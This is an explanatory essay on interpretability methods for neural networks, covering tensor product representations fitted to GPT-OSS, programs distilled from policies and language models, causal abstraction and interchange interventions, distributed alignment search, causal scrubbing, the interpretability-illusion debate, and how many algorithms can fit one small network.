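Attention programs don't explain how the network stores the information that its heads move. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for how this information is stored. If a network encoded "cats chase dogs" by adding up one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same encoding, so the network has to record which word goes where.

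*Tensor product representations*, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in the late 1980s, do this by binding each symbol to a position. The symbols, such as words, are known as *fillers* and the positions as *roles*. Every filler has a vector f and every role a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is a table in which every entry of f is multiplied by every entry of r. The encoding of a whole structure is

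W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b,

where the sum runs over all pairs of filler and role, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector.

For a small example, leave out the verb and let cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). With each table written out row by row, "cats chase dogs" becomes

cats ⊗ subject = (1, 0, 2, 0)

dogs ⊗ object = (3, 3, 1, 1)

sum = (4, 3, 3, 1).

"Dogs chase cats" gives (3, 0, 1, 0) + (1, 1, 2, 2) = (4, 1, 3, 2). The two sentences now have different vectors, whereas adding the word vectors alone would give (4, 3) for both. Subtracting the sum's second number from its first and its fourth from its third also recovers the subject. For "cats chase dogs", this gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is cats, and for "dogs chase cats", (3, 1), which is dogs.

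The matrix W represents any stretching, rotation or mixing that the network applies to these numbers. Suppose W turns (p, q, s, t) into (p + q, p − q, s + t, s − t), and b = (1, 0, 0, 1). The encoding of "cats chase dogs" is then (8, 1, 4, 3). Both steps can be reversed, so the encoding contains the same information even though it looks arbitrary.

The formula also predicts how to edit the encoding. To change the object from dogs to birds = (2, 2), we subtract W(dogs ⊗ object) and add W(birds ⊗ object). The difference is (−2, 0, 2, 0), so the new encoding is (6, 1, 6, 3), which is what the formula gives for "cats chase birds".

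### Fitting the formula to a network

McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, tests whether a network's vectors have this form. The researchers first choose the fillers and roles. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's results are as close as possible to the network's vectors. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

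They first applied the method to small networks that copy, reverse or rearrange lists of letters. In ten recurrent networks trained to reverse a list, the formula preserved at least 99.98 percent of the correct answers when each letter's role was its distance from both ends of the list. The formula did poorly when all letters shared one role, as expected if the network stores their order. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours also did worse than the distance roles, although there were 729 of them and only 21 distance roles. The good fit therefore does not come just from having many adjustable numbers.

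The most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. Its six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors in all 25 layers for every input token that could differ between problems. With the best choice of roles, the largest average gap from the original accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

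This test measures how many answers are correct, not how often they match the original model's. GPT-OSS solves only 76 percent of the syllogisms, so a model running on the formula's vectors could reach the same score while making different mistakes.

Preserving the answers also doesn't require reproducing the vectors in full. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) fitted the same formula to the vectors that three language models compute at the full stop of a simple sentence. The formula explained over 60 percent of the variance in each of the three, and over 90 percent in models designed to encode whole sentences. The remaining variance could be noise or information unrelated to the words' positions.

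In one of McCoy and colleagues' experiments, the formula worked better than the vectors it imitated. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector at the full stop. The network reconstructed 71 percent of the sentences exactly from vectors in a middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96 percent from the formula's versions of those vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has this structure only approximately, and that the formula removes the noise. If so, the formula describes an idealised version of the model's encoding.

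### Editing a symbol or its position

Interventions that change one part of this structure give better evidence that the model uses it. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS answers −14. McCoy and colleagues subtracted the formula's vectors for 3 in its position and added those for 8. If the model uses the structure, it should then answer −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8 percent of the time. Across 31 types of edit, with 100 trials each, the average success rate was 90.3 percent.

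Some edits changed a role instead of a filler, moving the adjective in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" so that the model continued as if the economists were polite. The researchers also had to edit the vectors of later tokens, because these carry information about earlier words. When they edited only the tokens concerned, changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. Information about structure is apparently more spread out across tokens than information about which words are present.

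An edit that moves an adjective might simply move it from the fifth word to the eighth, regardless of grammar. To test this, McCoy and colleagues paired edits that make the same change in word order but different changes in sentence structure. If only word order mattered, the two edits would be interchangeable. Edits succeeded at least 94 percent of the time on the right structure. On the wrong structure, most succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, but some succeeded far more often, up to 61 percent for one type of sentence with a relative clause. The model's encodings evidently reflect grammar, though some edits also seem to depend on word order.

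A close fit doesn't by itself show that the network binds symbols to roles systematically. The network could store an unrelated vector for every pair, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues built a network that does this with random vectors, and DISCOVER still fitted it well. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, W can act as a lookup table with an entry for each pair.

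They therefore repeated the fitting with some pairs left out, then tested the formula on those pairs. It failed completely on the network with random vectors, as it should, because the missing pairs could not be predicted from the others. For GPT-OSS, on every task except arithmetic, it did much better than would be possible without systematic binding. In a preliminary test with two unfamiliar pairs, accuracy was 43 percent for arithmetic and at least 94 percent for the other five tasks. The arithmetic edits show that the model uses the formula's vectors, but there is little evidence that it combines numbers and positions systematically.

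*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) also supports the general idea, using a different model. It recovered the board state from OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello, by treating squares as roles and the colours on them as fillers.

### A data structure or a procedure?

The formula describes a data structure. Finding it is like discovering that a program stores each sentence as a record with fields for subject, verb and object, without finding the functions that fill in the record or use it. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this limit by comparing their work to describing a finished feather, which doesn't explain how feathers grow. They don't claim that networks compute tensor products.

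Two steps of the procedure are missing. The first is assigning the roles. To encode a sentence, the formula requires an input that specifies which word is the subject, and McCoy and colleagues supply this with a parsing procedure they wrote for each task. GPT-OSS has to identify the subject from the text, and the formula doesn't describe how it does this.

The second is computing the answer. The formula replaces only the model's encoding of the problem. For −2 + 3 × −4, the fillers are the problem's digits and signs. There is no filler for the intermediate result −12, so the original weights in the rest of the network still have to multiply and add.

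The choice of roles also affects what one can conclude from a good fit. A formula with roles that count from both ends of a list would fit a network that counts only from the left, because the formula need not use the extra information. A good fit shows that the chosen roles are sufficient, but the network may not use all of them. Several other schemes for binding symbols are special cases of the same formula, so a good fit doesn't distinguish between them either.

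Within these limits, the formula can help researchers find a procedure. The fitted vectors let them read and change the variables of a possible program, if they guess the right roles. So far this has worked on narrow sets of problems and sentences. The analysis of GPT-OSS alone took over 3,000 GPU-hours.

### Programs fitted to behaviour alone

A program can also imitate a network without access to its internals. Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, where a system learns from rewards, did this before large language models existed. They wanted people to be able to read and check the *policy*, the rule that chooses the next action.

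Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a neural network to drive a car in a racing simulator. They then searched for a short program that acts like the network. The search minimises

Σ_h ‖program(h) − network(h)‖,

where h is a history of sensor readings and each function returns an action, such as how much to accelerate. To keep the search manageable, the researchers specified the general form of the program in advance, a set of standard controllers with conditions for switching between them.

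An imperfect program soon gets into situations that the network never meets, such as heading for a wall. Verma and colleagues therefore let each new program drive, recorded the situations it got into, and added the network's response to them to the data. With clearer names, the program they found for acceleration is:

```python
target = 0.44 if abs(track_position) < 0.001 else 0.40
acceleration = (3.97 * (target - rpm)
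                + 0.01 * sum(target - r for r in last_five_rpm)
                + 48.79 * (previous_rpm - rpm))
```

It keeps the engine speed near a target, which is slightly higher when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. It uses two of the 29 available sensors.

The program completes a lap and, although it performs worse than the network, it drives more smoothly and transfers more easily to new tracks. These differences are useful in a controller, but they make the program a less accurate explanation of how the network drives. The search for a program also stops when its reward no longer improves, so imitation is only a means to better driving. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports simple programs that swing up a pendulum almost as well as the neural policy they were extracted from, but policies can perform equally well while choosing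 different actions.

### Code distilled from language models

Language models can now write such programs themselves. Several recent projects call this distilling a model into code, but they use the term for quite different relationships between the code and the model.

Some programs written by language models solve a task without imitating the model. *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) had language models write and revise programs for 27 control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, and kept a revision only if it improved the score on the task. The best set of programs scored 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.656 for neural networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The programs express the language model's knowledge, but they don't predict what the model would do if it performed the tasks itself.

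In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs that decide which of two answers to a question is better, a job developers often give to language models. A committee of fewer than twenty programs matched the correct preference in 78.11 percent of cases on average, and GPT-5 did so in 85.72 percent. These figures measure agreement with the correct labels, not with a language model. If every case has two possible verdicts, the programs and GPT-5 could agree on anywhere from 64 to 92 percent of cases.

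*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a closer imitation, in which a Python function fitted to recorded inputs and outputs replaces one call to a language model within a larger system. If the function abstains, the system calls the model instead. Developers keep the function only if it rarely gives a wrong answer on new cases. But they can choose to fit it only to runs in which the whole system reached the right result, so it may not reproduce the model's typical mistakes.

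Tey and Jiang, in *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford course project, aim to explain the model's behaviour, mistakes included. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to buy houses described by price, size and distance from a school, and fitted a program to the answers. Condensed and with clearer names, it is:

```python
def recommend(price, area, school_distance):
    buy = price < 150_000 and area > 1_000 and school_distance > 0.2
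    return "yes" if buy else "no"
```

The program predicted 87 percent of new answers correctly. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often Gemini said no, because a program that always answers no might also do well. The last condition oddly rejects houses very close to a school, which may reflect the sample more than the model. In another test, Gemini had to pick its favourite of two numbers. A program that always returns the second number was right 72 percent of the time, which suggests a bias towards the second number that nobody would notice in a single answer.

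### What matching answers can establish

Writing programs like these doesn't require access to a model's weights, so outsiders can do it for commercial models whose weights are secret. The programs predict what a model will do on inputs similar to those already tried, and they can show a bias in one line of code. The range of inputs on which the predictions hold depends on which inputs were tested.

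Tey and Jiang studied this problem using 11 known programs in place of a language model. One program turned scores into grades. Its reconstruction had the right structure but put the boundary between A and B at 90 instead of 93. Only scores close to the boundary can reveal such an error, and a random sample may contain few of them. A small language model given 100 examples of each program's behaviour produced reconstructions that were right on 91 percent of test cases on average. The average was 61 percent for another model that had to choose which inputs to try. The two models differed in size and training, so the gap is not an exact measure of the difficulty of choosing inputs.

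Even if a program matched a language model on every input, the two could compute their answers differently, as bubble sort and selection sort do. The house program compares a price with 150,000, but Gemini may not represent that number anywhere. It might weigh price against size, or recall similar advice from its training data, and still give the same answers on the houses tested. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) allows for this kind of uncertainty when predicting agents' behaviour. It uses a language model to write many programs that could explain an agent's past actions, and assigns probabilities to them instead of choosing one.

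Tey and Jiang suggest using a recovered program as a hypothesis about the model's internal steps. Anyone with access to the weights could then look for the program's variables in the activations and change them to see whether the model's answers change as the program predicts.

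## How can one test whether a network implements a given algorithm?

To look for an algorithm's variables in a network's activations, we need a rule for what counts as finding them. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and colleagues developed the theory of causal abstraction, which provides such a rule by comparing the effects of interventions on the algorithm and on the network.

### The algorithm as a causal model

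The theory describes the algorithm in the same way as the network, as a set of variables and mechanisms. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small equality task as an example. The input is four bits, A1 to A4. The algorithm checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether the two results agree:

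```
B1 = 1 if A1 == A2 else 0
B2 = 1 if A3 == A4 else 0
C  = 1 if B1 == B2 else 0
```

They also built a network for this task by hand. Its first hidden layer has four units, where ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

The sum d = h1 + h2 is 0 if the first two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The sum e = h3 + h4 does the same for the last two. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(d − e), ReLU(e − d), d and e, and the output layer adds these up with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

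y = ReLU(|d − e| − 0.99 · (d + e))

An output of 0 stands for C = 1, and a positive output stands for C = 0. If one pair is equal and the other is not, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both pairs are unequal, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. The minus signs are essential, because with weights of +0.99 the output for two unequal pairs would be 1.98, which is wrong.

An *alignment map* specifies which part of the network's activations stands for which variable. Here, h1 and h2 stand for B1, which is 1 when h1 = h2, and h3 and h4 stand for B2. Geiger and colleagues show that every such map combines three kinds of simplification. The map ignores some parts of the network, here the second hidden layer. It groups others into one variable, and it treats different activations as the same value. For example, (h1, h2) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) both mean B1 = 0.

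### Swapping in a value from another run

To test the map, researchers use an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching. They run the network on a *base* input but replace the activations for one variable with those from a run on a *source* input. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. With base (0, 0, 0, 0) and source (1, 0, 0, 0), swapping B1 gives:

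| | First pair | Second pair | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm on the base | B1 = 1 | B2 = 1 | 1 |
| Algorithm with B1 from the source | B1 = 0 | B2 = 1 | 0 |
| Network on the base | h1, h2 = 0, 0 | h3, h4 = 0, 0 | 0, which stands for 1 |
| Network with h1 and h2 from the source | h1, h2 = 1, 0 | h3, h4 = 0, 0 | 0.01, which stands for 0 |

The output changes as the algorithm predicts. A harder case uses the same source with the base (0, 0, 1, 0). The answer for each input alone is 0. After the swap, both pairs are unequal, so the algorithm's answer is 1. The network now outputs 0, which also stands for the answer 1, although neither original run gave that answer.

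The test can also rule out an algorithm that gets every output right. A rival algorithm could compare the first bit with the third and the second with the fourth, then check whether the results agree. For bits, its output matches the original's on all 16 inputs. But if the base input is (0, 0, 0, 0) and the rival's first variable is given the value it has on (1, 1, 0, 0), its output changes from 1 to 0. In the network, all four hidden units are 0 on both inputs, so swapping their values can't change the output.

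*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. For a single variable V, it is

IIA = (1/|X|²) · Σ_{b,s} [N(b, Z ← Z(s)) = A(b, V ← V(s))].

The sum runs over every base b and source s in the set of inputs X. N is the network's answer when the activations Z that stand for V come from the source, and A is the algorithm's answer when the value of V comes from the source. The bracket is 1 if the answers are equal and 0 otherwise. In the example, there are 16² = 256 pairs for each variable, and the answers match for all of them, so the IIA is 100 percent. If base and source were always the same input, the formula would only measure how often the network and the algorithm give the same output.

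### Finding variables that neurons share

The hand-built network keeps each variable in its own units, but trained networks usually spread variables over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that computes whether two bits are both 1. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees:

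h1 = 0.94 · x1 − 0.34 · x2

h2 = 0.34 · x1 + 0.94 · x2

y = h1 + h2 − 1.8

The answer is yes if y is positive. If h1 stands for the first bit, replacing its value on the base input (0, 1) with its value on the source input (1, 1) should change the answer from no to yes. But y becomes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still no. The network does contain the first bit, but it is spread across the hidden units. Rotating the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives y = 0.08, so the answer changes to yes.

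Their method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), learns such a rotation by gradient descent. The researchers choose a layer, an algorithm and the number of dimensions for each variable. They then adjust the rotation until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible, without changing the network's weights. If a variable occupies a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

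new activations = base + ((source − base) · v) v.

Everything at right angles to v keeps its value from the base run.

The researchers applied DAS to a network that had learned the equality task from examples, with random vectors as the objects to compare. In the first hidden layer, the best alignment reached an IIA of 100 percent, compared with 73 percent for the best alignment that assigned variables to separate groups of neurons. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the data used to learn the rotation. An alternative algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and does everything else in the last step, scored about 50 percent, no better than chance.

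A subspace can get a perfect score for a variable while storing only the inputs needed to compute it. In another experiment, the language model BERT had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, for example with "taxi" replaced by "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But when the researchers searched within that subspace, they could separate it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The model had stored the words separately and apparently had not yet compared them. The same check on the equality network found no trace of the first object's identity, so that network did store the result of the comparison.

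A flexible search can also find structure that training never produced. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance on small random networks, but it could on random networks whose hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. Restricting the search to rotations limits this risk. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm.

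Trying different numbers of dimensions takes a lot of computation for larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of each subspace together with the rotation. The paper applied it to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model, on the task of determining whether a price lies between two bounds. A later paper by some of the same researchers put the IIA at around 85 percent, even on inputs unlike those used to learn the alignment.

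### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed *causal scrubbing* in 2022. Unlike an interchange intervention, which tests whether the output changes when it should, causal scrubbing tests whether the output stays the same when it should. The hypothesis must specify which parts of the network matter and which property of the input each part carries. The researchers then replace each part's activations with those from a random input that shares this property. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get activations from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

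Suppose the equality network receives the input (1, 0, 0, 0). The first two units should matter only because the first pair is unequal, so their values, 1 and 0, can be replaced with 0 and 1, their values on (0, 1, 1, 0). The other two units can take their values from any input whose second pair is equal, such as (0, 1, 1, 1). The output is still 0.01. If the first two units carried only the value of the first bit, replacing their values with those from (1, 1, 0, 1), which are 0 and 0, would also leave the output unchanged. The output becomes 0, so they don't carry only the first bit.

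Geiger and colleagues treat causal scrubbing as a special case of causal abstraction, but the two tests catch different mistakes. Swapping a single variable leaves the rest of the base run in place, so it can miss a contribution that the hypothesis omits. Causal scrubbing randomises that contribution too, and the network's performance drops. However, causal scrubbing can't detect a part that the hypothesis includes but the network doesn't use, because replacing an unused part doesn't lower performance. An interchange intervention on that part reveals the mistake, since the predicted change in the output doesn't happen. Causal scrubbing also usually compares average performance, so improvements on some inputs can cancel out losses on others.

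A hypothesis can pass both tests even if it includes detail that the network doesn't represent. Suppose the hypothesis is that h1 and h2 carry the exact values of the first two bits. Every swap still gives the predicted output, and causal scrubbing changes nothing. Yet both units are 0 for (0, 0) and for (1, 1), so they can't distinguish the two. The full definition of causal abstraction rules this hypothesis out because identical activations can't represent two different values, but measuring IIA on outputs alone does not.

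### What does an IIA of 85 percent mean?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that an IIA of 100 percent makes the algorithm a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions performed. They also argue that below 100 percent, a higher IIA justifies more confidence in using the algorithm in place of the network.

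How much confidence a high IIA justifies depends on what a useless alignment would score. In the network that checks whether two bits are both 1, wrongly aligning h1 with the first bit gives the predicted answer for 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source, an IIA of 94 percent, failing only on the pair described above. A component with no effect on the output would score 75 percent on this task, because only a quarter of the swaps should change the answer. On the equality task, it would score 50 percent. Given that baseline, an IIA of 85 percent could mean that the network changed its answer correctly in only 70 percent of the swaps that should have changed it.

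It is therefore more informative to report swaps that should change the answer separately from those that should not. The results then support only the claim that, on these inputs, the algorithm predicts the effect of the reported number of swaps. They don't show that the network runs the algorithm 85 percent of the time, or that the remaining swaps fail at random.

Strictly speaking, a network with an imperfect score implements a different algorithm, perhaps the proposed one with some exceptions. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues accept that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for instance if the exceptions are errors that further training would tend to correct. They also warn that a variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. More powerful search methods make this kind of overfitting more likely, so it is important to test the variable on new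 kinds of input.

### Do subspace swaps activate dormant pathways?

A successful swap shows that a subspace can control the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that the network may not normally use that subspace at all. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It has the hidden activations (x, 0, x) and the output

y = 0 · h1 + 2 · h2 + 1 · h3.

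Only h3 carries the number to the output. The first unit is disconnected. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one, and swap along it from x = 5 into x = 1:

base = (1, 0, 1), source = (5, 0, 5)

change along v = (2, 2, 0)

new activations = (3, 2, 1)

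y = 2 · 2 + 1 = 5

The output is now the source's number because the swap transferred the difference between the two runs from the disconnected unit to the dormant unit. This makes it look as if v had carried the number. No input could produce these activations, because h2 is always 0 in a normal run.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and then John gives some milk to someone. The model has to complete the sentence with the name that appears only once, here Mary. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for this information in the MLP's activations and in the residual stream. Every swap in their test was meant to change the model's answer, so a swap with no effect scores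 zero:

| What they swapped | Loss of preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

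The preference is the difference between the two names' logits, so a loss of 100 percent means the model no longer prefers either name on average. Swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect, even though swapping all of the MLP's activations had almost none. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero also eliminated most of the effect. There are many such disconnected directions, since these weights map at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero.

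Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" for this effect. They point out that an IIA of 4.2 percent is a failure, so nobody relying on IIA would have concluded that the MLP carries the information. Makelov and colleagues favor measuring the loss of preference because several components often perform a task together, and three components with such an effect could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues reply that this measure can be large even when the output barely changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, about half the preference is gone, but the answer is the same.

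They also argue that the test for disconnected parts rejects good explanations. In the copying network, h3 is clearly the right unit, but removing the disconnected part of its direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the swap then gives 1.8 instead of 5. This argument depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues define a swap for directions of length 1, and after rescaling to that length, the swap gives 5 again. But the rescaled test also accepts the misleading direction v, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

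A deeper disagreement is about what counts as a real variable. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the copying network's hidden layer would make v the direction that carries the number and h3 a mixture. One could also say that such a layer contains two copies of the variable whose effects normally cancel out, and that the swap disturbs only one. Wu and colleagues consider finding such structure a discovery about how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues find this reading implausible for language models, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair of copies.

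On either reading, the MLP as a whole contributes almost nothing to this behaviour, so an algorithm that assigns the variable to it would misdescribe a normal run. A simple way to detect this is to compare a subspace swap with a swap of the whole component. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues also found an IIA of about 70 percent. They traced the information mainly to the attention heads of layer 8. No single head was enough, which suggests the heads carry it jointly.

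Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. The matching algorithm only has to return the source's answer, and many directions might do that for one pair. Wu and colleagues recommend learning an alignment from many examples and testing it on others.

### Sorting inputs by whether the explanation holds

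*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls these methods "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. A good candidate is easy to think of for equality or copying, but not for most of what a language model does, and researchers can't tell from a low IIA how to improve the candidate. Programs extracted from the weights or fitted to behaviour could serve as candidates, but they too may be only partly right.

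Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the pattern of failed swaps to improve a partly successful candidate. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that any failures are due to the explanation.
2. Find an alignment with DAS or a similar method.
3. Swap between pairs of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer. Then look for large groups, called buckets, in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are linked.
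4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

They first tested it on a GPT-2 model they had trained to evaluate the formula (o1 and o2) or o3, where each of the three conditions compares two tokens. They began with an algorithm that has only one variable, the final answer. At one point in the network, DAS found a partial match with an IIA of about 78 percent. The method split the inputs into two buckets, one where "o1 and o2" was false and one where it was true.

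This split makes sense if that point in the network carries only o3. When "o1 and o2" is false, the answer equals o3, so swapping o3 has the same effect as swapping the answer. When "o1 and o2" is true, the answer is always true, so no swap should change it. Swaps between the buckets can fail, for example when the source's answer is true only because of o1 and o2. If each condition is true half the time, a point that carries only o3 would have an expected IIA of 81 percent, close to what the researchers found. So a point can score about 80 percent even if it carries a different variable than the proposed one.

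Li and colleagues therefore added "o1 and o2" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which separated o1 from o2. They recovered the original formula rather than the equivalent "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)", which gives the same answers through different steps.

They next studied how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, retrieves facts from a list of ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer". The hypothesis was that the model finds the relevant sentence's position and then looks up the answer there. Only 24 percent of the input pairs were linked. The good bucket contained mainly questions about the first three sentences and the last one, and the hypothesis mostly failed for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by inspecting each position.

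A classifier that used only the sentence's position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90 percent. Another classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The inputs it selected had an IIA of 98 percent, so the model's activations contain information beyond the sentence's position about which inputs the hypothesis holds for.

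In the third experiment, the researchers looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents the language spoken in a city, separately from its country or continent. The IIA was only 14.3 percent, but the method found one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 percent. These high scores are weak evidence that the subspace represents language, because swapping one English-speaking city for another shouldn't change the answer, and so even a subspace with no effect would score well. Li and colleagues also conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups but doesn't represent language in general. A high score within a bucket is informative only if the variable takes different values there, as position does in the Gemma experiment.

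The researcher must still give the method a task and a first candidate. Most of the hypotheses tested so far have a single variable, and Li and colleagues expect large, reliable buckets to be harder to find when several variables interact and small errors in each alignment add up.

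## Can several different algorithms fit the same network?

A network that passes an intervention test for one algorithm may also pass it for others. The number of others depends on how much freedom researchers have to choose which activations stand for a variable. Philosophers have argued about the same freedom since the 1980s, in debates over what it takes for a physical object to run a particular program.

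### Does a rock run every program?

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. We can therefore call its states in the first minute s1, those in the second minute s2, and so on. Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, A and B. If A means "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B means "s2, s4 or s6", the rock follows the automaton exactly:

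| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. As Shagrir recounts in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, John Searle argued in 1992 that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor. Kolen's objection to automata extraction concerned the same freedom to choose how to divide up a system's states.

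Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping covers only the states the rock happened to pass through, whereas a program also determines what would happen in other circumstances. If the automaton has a state C that leads to D, an object that implements it must have a physical state for C that would lead to the physical state for D. Putnam's construction doesn't guarantee this. Interchange interventions test a similar requirement, because they put a network into states that it wouldn't reach on the base input alone. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers with a weaker claim that every open physical system implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through in a finite period. Even if Bishop is right, one such sequence isn't enough to predict what a network will do on other inputs.

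Chalmers also found that his requirement is not strict enough. Under it, a device that lists its inputs and always outputs 0 needs only a small addition to implement an automaton that tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Each possible list of inputs determines which state the automaton would be in, so we can map the list to that state. Every transition is then correct, including those for inputs the device never receives. The addition covers states that no input leads to, and the device still does no arithmetic.

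His remedy is to describe a program's state as a set of parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect each other as the program prescribes. Very few systems meet this condition for a complex program, but the condition is too strict for most trained networks, because their variables share neurons. Researchers relax it with alignment maps, such as the rotations used in DAS, which again raises the question of how much freedom to allow the maps.

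### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Many algorithms build XOR from simpler logic gates. One computes "a or b" and "a and b", then checks that the first is true and the second false. Another computes "a and not b" and "b and not a", then checks whether either is true. The researchers counted 56 such algorithms, including only formulas that a network of this depth could implement.

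They first tested every possible subgraph of the network by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if everything above 0.5 counts as true, and "and" if the boundary is at 1.5. The choice affects which gates are possible for later neurons, so many combinations fail, but an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit remained, or about 45,500 in total.

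Starting from an algorithm gave a similar result. The researchers took two of the candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could represent their variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100 percent, including some for each algorithm. These mappings are minimal, meaning that when several differed only in how many activations they covered, the researchers counted just one.

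Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that included most of the network. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

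Fewer rival explanations fit a network when it had to learn several logic gates at once, presumably because it had less spare capacity for each. The decline was statistically significant up to four gates but not beyond. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so fewer explanations may fit them than these figures suggest, but nobody has shown that only one does.

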